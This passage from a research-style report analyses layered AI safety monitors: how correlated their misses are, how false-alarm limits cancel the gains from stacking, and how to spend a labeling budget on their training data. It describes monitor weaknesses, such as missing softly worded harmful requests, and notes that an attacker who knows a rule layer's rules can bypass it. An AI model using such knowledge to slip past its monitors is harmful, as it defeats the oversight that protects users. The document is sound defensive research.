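The rule layer missed more than GPT-5.5 when each ran alone, but it was the better addition to the stack, most clearly when reviews count as misses. The extra cloud-security rules added nothing to the stack because the judges had already caught nearly everything those rules caught. The blocklist differed from the other layers, but that was not enough to make it a useful addition.

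The comparison favors the rule layer because Yang did not hold the false-alarm rate fixed. The layer raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges shared at most one of them. Adding the layer to any of these judges under the any-flag rule would therefore block at least 16 more harmless actions, or 6.5%. If the developer had instead made the existing judges stricter, with the same increase in false alarms, they might have caught some of the actions they missed.

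### Requests that the model would answer

A monitor that flags a harmful request prevents no harm if the model would have refused it anyway. In a collection of 41,944 prompts and responses from seven models, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts aimed at Llama 2, but hardly any of the blocked prompts would have succeeded without it.

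*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measures how often monitors miss harmful requests that the model answers. It uses 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. Seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, missed between 153 and 321 of these 344 requests.

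The table shows the overlap for some pairs. The last two columns follow from the study's counts.

| Pair of monitors | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe and attention probe | 270 and 259 | 231 | 203 | 0.45 |
| WildGuard and attention probe | 177 and 259 | 162 | 133 | 0.39 |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 177 and 245 | 166 | 126 | 0.51 |
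| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 177 and 153 | 108 | 79 | 0.34 |
| Attention probe and gpt-oss-safeguard | 259 and 153 | 116 | 115 | 0.01 |

The two probes were trained on the same 3,000 prompts from WildGuard's dataset, so the monitors in the first two rows share training data. Their correlations are not unusually high, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which come from different developers, overlap more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows a written policy, overlaps least with the attention probe. That low overlap may be partly noise, since rerunning gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests. The monitors also differ in base model, size and input, and Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the same public data as WildGuard, so the table can't isolate the effect of shared training data.

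All of these monitors seem to share the weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. One experiment left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording. The share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The model being protected responds to wording in much the same way, so the monitors tend to miss the requests it answers.

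Stacking helped very little once the whole stack had to stay within a 1% false-alarm rate. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair under the any-flag rule missed 163, because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair's combined false alarms within the limit. All seven together missed 184. When the study averaged two monitors' scores instead, only one of the 21 pairs did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. That pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 133.

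At these stricter thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independent monitors would have, but the excess was never more than 23. Even with fully independent misses, the best pair under the any-flag rule would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. That monitor complicates the comparison because it gives so many prompts nearly the same score that tightening its threshold loses many catches. Still, the result shows that a limit on false alarms can cancel nearly all the benefit of lower correlation. In another setting, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that the average correlation between monitors barely predicted what an ensemble gained, and that monitors became more alike as they became more competent.

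Better training data helped far more than stacking monitors. The study fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, each in all three wordings. On requests kept out of training, the share of softly worded harmful requests that Qwen3Guard missed and the model answered fell from 78% to 6%. However, the share of harmless prompts containing an alarming word that it flagged rose from 0.4% to 9%. Several monitors had the same weakness because of their original training examples, and new examples that addressed it removed most of it in one monitor without any change in how data were divided.

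### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Randomly splitting the training data can't remove the overlap in failures that comes from item difficulty, so the larger that overlap is, the less a split could achieve.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded without any safeguard. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation between layers, excluding the guard model, from 0.585 to 0.17, a fall of 71%. Difficulty explained 83% of the correlation under a second method, which models the correlation that difficulty alone would produce. Difficulty explained much less in their other experiments, at 48% with the second kind of attack and 34% on Llama 2.

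Yang scored each dangerous action by how many of the other layers missed it. This measure of difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how Yang counted reviews. For the two judges that jointly missed 5.2% instead of 1.1%, this would leave roughly 1.6 to 2.8 points for all other causes. Shared fine-tuning examples can't be the main remaining cause, since Yang used the judges without training them on labeled actions. The rest could come from similar pretraining or from kinds of difficulty that the score did not capture.

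The three studies also differ in ways that affect how far their results apply elsewhere.

| | Attacks on open models | Agent actions | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 requests, attacked repeatedly | 560 actions | 344 requests |
| Attacker | Adapts to each safeguard | None | None |
| Limit on false alarms | 1% for some layers, none for the stack | None | 1% for the whole stack |
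| Overlap explained by difficulty | 34% to 83% | 32% to 62% | Not estimated |
| Layers known to share training data | The two probes | None | WildGuard, the two probes and Latent Guard |

The presence of an attacker probably matters most. On fixed test cases, the rule layer caught nearly everything that the judge missed. But Yang points out that anyone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. The rule layer then catches nothing, and the pair's joint miss rate rises from 1.3% to at least the 10.5% that the judge misses alone. A low correlation on ordinary test cases is some evidence of protection against accidents and careless misuse, but much weaker evidence of protection against a determined attacker, who will look for whatever weaknesses the layers share.

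### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained safety classifiers on disjoint data and counted the harmful items they all miss. In the three studies above, layers that share training data also have other things in common, and layers that don't share it differ in nearly everything else. The two probes, for example, had the same training prompts, the same target network and almost the same design, so any of these could explain their overlap.

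In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on differently sampled data to detect jailbreaks and hidden instructions, then averaged their scores. The average reached an F1 of 0.92 on 50 test items, compared with 0.87 and 0.81 for two of the networks alone. But the networks differed in their training goals as well as their data, since one sorted text into 15 classes. The number of attacks that all three missed also can't be determined from the F1 score for the average.

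The experiment by Islam and colleagues described earlier has a more suitable design. They trained nine classifiers on one frozen base model, one for each combination of three datasets and three random seeds. Pairs trained on the same dataset with different seeds could represent shared data, and pairs trained on different datasets could represent separate sourcing. Running all nine on the same harmful prompts and counting the prompts that both classifiers in a pair miss would give a first answer with little effort. This would not test a random split, and the datasets differ in size and labeling rules as well as in source.

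Comparing existing products probably won't settle the question, because few developers disclose enough about their training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors of hidden instructions in text that AI agents read. Only two of the detectors have developers who publish enough to check what they were trained on.

The direct test described earlier, with some pairs trained on the whole pool and others on separate halves, would need two more controls. The first is to run the unprotected model on the test prompts and count joint misses only among the requests it answers. The second is to use pairs trained on the same data with different seeds as the baseline, much as Alotaibi and Ahmed used repeat attacks.

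The test set would need roughly 2,500 to 5,000 harmful items to reliably detect the difference in the earlier example, where dividing the data lowered the joint miss rate from 4.32% to 3.25%. The exact number depends on how often the two pairs miss the same items. None of the three studies counted joint misses on more than 560 different harmful requests or actions. Researchers would also have to repeat the training on many random splits, because a single split could favor either arrangement by chance.

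## Calculating how to spend a fixed labeling budget

Without such an experiment, a developer can only calculate which way of spending a labeling budget should work best. The result depends heavily on the error correlations, which the developer has to guess.

### Five plans

The illustrative learning curve gives the miss rate of each classifier. It counts only harmful examples, so a "label" here means a label on a harmful example, and a real project would pay for harmless ones as well. The five plans are:

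- One classifier trains on 10,000 labels.
- Two different classifiers, perhaps with different base models, train on the same 10,000.
- Two classifiers train on disjoint halves of the 10,000.
- Two classifiers train on separately sourced sets of 10,000 each, which doubles the cost.
- Two teams label the same 10,000 items, and each classifier trains on one team's labels. The developer pays for twice as many labels but collects the items only once.

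The last two plans use 20,000 labels, so the table also shows what two classifiers would achieve if they shared 20,000 labels on different items.

| Plan | Labels | Assumed error correlation | Joint misses, thresholds fixed | Joint misses, 1% limit, overlapping false alarms | Joint misses, 1% limit, independent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10,000 | none | 9.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
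| Two sharing all the data | 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Two on halves, correlation falls a lot | 10,000 | 0.3 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Two on halves, correlation falls a little | 10,000 | 0.45 | 5.4% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Two on separate sets | 20,000 | 0.3 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Two teams, same items | 20,000 | 0.4 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Two sharing all the data | 20,000 | 0.5 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

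In the "thresholds fixed" column, every layer flags 0.67% of harmless items, regardless of how many the whole stack flags. By this measure, adding a second classifier trained on the same labels is very worthwhile, because it cuts misses from 9.0% to 4.9% without any new labels.

Dividing the 10,000 labels between the two classifiers helps only if the correlation falls below the break-even value of about 0.40 given earlier. If it falls to 0.3, the pair trained on divided labels does slightly better than a pair sharing twice as many labels.

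The last two columns hold the whole stack to a 1% false-alarm rate, again assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. A single classifier can use the entire 1%, so it now misses 6.8%. Pairs that share data have false alarms with a correlation of 0.5 in both columns and stay within the limit without any change. For the other pairs, false alarms are assumed to be as strongly correlated as misses in the first column and independent in the second.

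When false alarms are independent, dividing the data no longer helps, even with an error correlation of 0.3. The pair trained on halves misses 4.9%, the same as the pair that shares everything. The advantage of separate sets over sharing 20,000 labels shrinks from 0.8 points to about 0.1. Having two teams label the same items tied with sharing 20,000 labels when the thresholds were fixed, but is now clearly worse.

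Separate sourcing tends to make the layers' false alarms differ and lowers each layer's accuracy on the other's content. If unfamiliar content raised each layer's miss rate from 9.0% to 11%, the joint miss rate would be 4.1% even with thresholds fixed and a correlation of 0.3, and separate sourcing would lose its advantage over sharing.

A developer who buys labels from two sources can also pool the two sets and train both classifiers on all 20,000 labels. Each classifier then learns from both sources, but a mistake in either set goes into both classifiers' training data.

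### Sharing part of the data

A developer can also give both classifiers a shared core and divide the rest. If a share c of N labels goes into the core, then

labels per classifier = N(1 + c)/2

share of each classifier's labels that the other also has = 2c/(1 + c)

If a third of 10,000 labels are in the shared core, each classifier trains on about 6,667 labels, half of which are also used to train the other. Each classifier misses 9.9%, compared with 10.6% when they train on disjoint halves and 9.0% when both train on all the labels.

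Whether this compromise beats both extremes depends on how quickly the correlation rises with overlap. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 for disjoint halves and 0.5 for full sharing, so that both extremes have a joint miss rate of about 4.9%. If the correlation rises in proportion to the overlap, it is 0.45 with the one-third core, and the joint miss rate is 5.0%, slightly worse than at either extreme.

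If the correlation rises with the square of the overlap, it is only 0.425, and the joint miss rate is 4.8%. This could happen if classifiers learn each shared mistake from a pair of examples. Two classifiers would then learn the same mistake only if both examples were in the core, which happens about a quarter of the time when half of each training set is shared.

Even in this favorable case, partial overlap lowers the joint miss rate by about 0.1 percentage points. If the correlation for disjoint halves is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the best shared core is small and the gain is even smaller. A randomly chosen shared core is therefore hardly worth the trouble. There is a better case for sharing only the scarce examples of rare harms, as described earlier.

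### A second label or a new item

Paying two people to label the same item can reduce labeling errors, but the same money could buy a label on a new item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this choice with decision trees on 12 datasets, flipping labels at random to imitate careless labelers. If each labeler is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

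q = 3p² − 2p³

If three labelers are each right 80% of the time, their majority label is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority label is right 97.2% of the time.

Collecting an item often costs money too. Sheng and colleagues tested a case in which an item cost three times as much as a label and labelers were right only 60% of the time. When they combined labels by majority vote, buying five labels per item did better than buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

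For simple learners, if labeling mistakes are random and each label is correct with probability p, an example is worth about (2p − 1)² of a correctly labeled one. The next table uses this rough estimate to show why the cost of an item matters so much. It converts a budget that would pay for 12,000 labels into the equivalent number of correctly labeled examples.

| Labeler accuracy | Free items, one label each | Free items, three labels each | Items cost three labels, one label each | Items cost three labels, three labels each |
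|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 480 | 350 | 120 | 175 |
| 80% | 4,320 | 2,509 | 1,080 | 1,255 |
| 90% | 7,680 | 3,565 | 1,920 | 1,782 |

When items are free, collecting one label per item is best at every level of labeler accuracy. When an item costs as much as three labels, collecting three labels per item is best if labelers are right less than about 87% of the time.

This approximation doesn't always hold for real learners. Sheng and colleagues found that when items were free and labelers were right 60% of the time, relabeling 100 examples of edible and poisonous mushrooms worked better than labeling new ones. With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, labeling new examples worked better. They explain that relabeling helps most when the learning curve has flattened. Decision trees also tend to fit individual wrong labels, so clean labels may matter more for them than for learners that average out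 the mistakes.

Collecting only one label per item is more attractive when the training method allows for labeling errors. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, compare each worker's labels with the predictions of a partly trained model, give less weight to workers who often disagree with it, and then retrain the model. For yes-or-no labels, they derived that one label per item is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, assuming that unlabeled items are free and the fixed budget is large.

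That figure comes from an upper limit on the error, and in their experiments single labels did best even with much worse workers, including in a test on CIFAR-10 photographs where about 80% of the simulated workers chose labels at random. Single labels also did best with real crowd workers, when the team spread 35,000 labels over photographs at one to seven labels each. With an older method that can't estimate workers' reliability from single labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five.

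More recent work also mostly favors labeling new items. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports that a fixed number of labels works better for training search engines when spread over more queries. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of people would label emotions in conversations. Spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 combinations of budget and dataset, and significantly better in 14. A second vote on the same item still helped, but by less than half as much as the first.

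*ActiveLab* (2023) presents a method for choosing between relabeling old items and labeling new ones, and finds that relabeling is vital once more than 20% of labels are wrong. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) also reports some benefit from repeated labels on a tight budget, but its task is drawing boxes around objects in images, which leaves more room for small errors than answering yes or no.

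A developer can estimate labelers' accuracy from how often they agree. Two independent labelers who are each right 82.5% of the time agree on about 71% of yes-or-no items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about the most contested topics and on more than 90% about the clearest ones. Second labels would therefore be most useful on the contested topics.

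Choosing which items to relabel works better than giving every item the same number of labels. Sheng and colleagues collected extra labels for items where the labels conflicted and the model was unsure. With labelers who were right 60% of the time, average accuracy across the 12 datasets rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. For a stack, the most useful items to recheck may be the first classifier's apparent misses. In the earlier example, a third of these were labeling mistakes.

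All these calculations assume that labeling mistakes are random slips. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats them as rare, independent events. Under that assumption, it makes no difference whether the same person or someone else rechecks an item. But it matters a lot if the first person misunderstood the rules, because that person would repeat the mistake, and so would a colleague with the same training.

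### When two teams should label the same items

Another way to use a second label per item is to have a second team provide it, then train each classifier on a different team's labels. This doesn't remove random labeling mistakes, but it keeps both classifiers from learning the same team's misunderstanding. It also doesn't add kinds of examples missing from the dataset, since both classifiers still train on the same items.

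If items are free, this plan of labeling 10,000 items twice beats sharing 20,000 different items only when the correlation is below about 0.41. If collecting an item costs three times as much as labeling it, 10,000 items with two labels each cost the same as 12,500 with one. Two classifiers sharing those 12,500 jointly miss 4.6%, and the break-even correlation rises to 0.47. Because the plan compares better when items are expensive to collect, it suits attacks that experts write by hand, or harmful requests that someone has to search for in real traffic, better than synthetic prompts. All these figures are for fixed thresholds in each layer.

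Some developers may already have the second set of labels. According to the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), most hate-speech datasets have several annotators per example. A developer who kept the individual labels could train each classifier on a different annotator group's labels at no extra labeling cost. But if all the annotators followed the same guidelines, a mistake in the guidelines would still affect both classifiers.

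### What labels cost

Prices vary so much that the best plan for one kind of label can be a poor plan for another. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowd workers £9 an hour, and GPT-5.2 labeled the same kind of comments through OpenAI's bulk service. The human study cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or about 8 cents per comment. Some comments had three or six labels, so the cost per label was about 5 cents.

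Violent and sexual text costs more to label. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reports that OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for such labels in 2021 and 2022. The rate also covered quality analysts and team leaders. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70.

Specialists cost far more still. The median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour in December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates from $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance, depending on the platform, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 for civil rights attorneys.

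The investment-research site Sacra puts average expert earnings above $85 an hour on Mercor, a platform that supplies specialists to AI companies. Sacra also says contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay, so an hour of a specialist's time would cost the customer at least $120 to $140.

| Source of the label | Approximate price per item |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.001 |
| Crowd workers, short comments | $0.08 |
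| Outsourced team, violent and sexual text | $0.45 to $0.75 by the workers' count, $1.60 by Sama's |
| Specialist who judges 20 items an hour | $6 to $7 |

The specialist's speed is an assumption, and someone checking long technical answers could be much slower.

At these prices, one crowd label costs as much as about 80 labels from GPT-5.2. Hakimi and colleagues trained the same type of classifier separately on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, and on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The average F1 across the two classes was 0.771 with the GPT-5.2 labels and 0.726 with the human labels. The GPT-5.2 labels also gave better results with two of the three other networks they tried. Crowd workers also labeled the test set, so the comparison, if anything, favored the human labels.

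Like synthetic examples, labels this cheap largely remove the reason to divide a pool. The remaining question is whether different models make different mistakes. GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labeled comments about border control as hostile far more often than humans did, by 49 and 55 percentage points. On welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 was within a point of the human rate and Qwen3.5 was 16 points above it. Two classifiers trained on these models' labels would both flag too many comments about border control, but only the one trained on Qwen3.5's labels would also flag too many about welfare and economic competition. Under the any-flag rule, the stack would raise false alarms on both topics.

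Human labels can correct some of the mistakes models make. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) adapted a small hate-speech classifier to new datasets. The classifier ranked a hateful post above a harmless one 67% of the time without adaptation, 86% after training on confident labels from the language model Llama 3, and 91% with the best mixtures of those labels and 2,000 human ones. They needed between 200 and 800 human labels to beat the best method that used none. How they chose the items for humans to label mattered less than whether they also used the model's labels.

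This suggests a practical way to partly overlap the training data. A developer could give both classifiers the same few thousand carefully checked human labels, then give each a large private set labeled by a different model. Shubeli and colleagues trained single classifiers, so their results show that classifiers trained on such mixtures are accurate, but not that two of them would miss different examples.

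Whether to buy cheap labels or accurate ones depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares accurate labels with weaker ones, at arbitrarily set prices of $1 and 10 cents each. Across five question-answering tasks, the best purchase was only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture with a few hundred dollars, and only accurate labels with more than $1,024. Once a model has enough examples, errors in the weak labels limit it more than the number of labels does.

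### The fixed costs of a second team

A second team adds fixed costs because someone has to write its guidelines, select and train its labelers, and check its work. *Web(er) of Hate* notes that small, hand-picked teams can label more consistently because researchers can give them extra training and hold meetings to settle disagreements, though those meetings also take paid time.

Hakimi and colleagues spent £72 of their £234 in wages, or 31%, on a qualification test and a pilot. The platform charged a further £78. The comments from the qualification test and pilot also became part of the test set, but a second team would have had to go through much the same process. The researchers saved money by giving GPT-5.2 the same guidelines as the human workers instead of writing a second set, but any mistake in the guidelines then affects both sets of labels.

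Setting up a second team leaves less money for labels. The next table assumes a budget that would buy 20,000 labels from one team. It shows how much of that budget the second team's fixed costs can take before two separate sets, with an error correlation of 0.3, do no better than sharing all 20,000 labels.

| Assumption about false alarms | Labels each team must still supply | Largest affordable fixed cost |
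|---|---|---|
| Each layer's threshold fixed | 4,400 | 56% of the budget |
| 1% limit for the stack, correlation of 0.3 | 5,900 | 41% |
| 1% limit for the stack, independent | 9,000 | 10% |

With thresholds fixed and an error correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the affordable share falls from 56% to about 6%.

Suppose writing new guidelines takes a specialist 80 hours at $130 an hour, a dozen labelers train for 10 hours each at $12.50 an hour, and a specialist checks 200 items at $6.50 each. The second team would cost $13,200 before it labeled anything for training. A developer with a budget of $12,000, enough for 20,000 labels at 60 cents each, could not afford the team. If the budget covered a million labels, the same costs would be about 2% of it.

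A second human team also exposes more people to disturbing material. All four Sama workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred, and Sama ended the project eight months early. OpenAI's contracts involved three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sourcing the data separately would require at least two teams for each subject.

### Paying for the test set

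The developer also needs labels to find out whether the chosen plan works. The direct test described earlier would need at least 2,500 harmful items. Taking them from a pool of 10,000 leaves 7,500 for training and raises the joint miss rate from 4.9% to 5.3% for two classifiers that share data. That 0.4-point increase could offset almost half of the 0.9 points that dividing the data would gain in the most favorable case above.

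Test items usually need more reliable labels than training items, because a harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful can look like a joint miss. But relabeling every test item may not be the best use of money. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget for comparing two models is better spent on labeling more items than on repeated labels. A developer could label each test item once and recheck only the items that both classifiers miss. With 2,500 items and a joint miss rate of 5%, this would require about 125 second labels.
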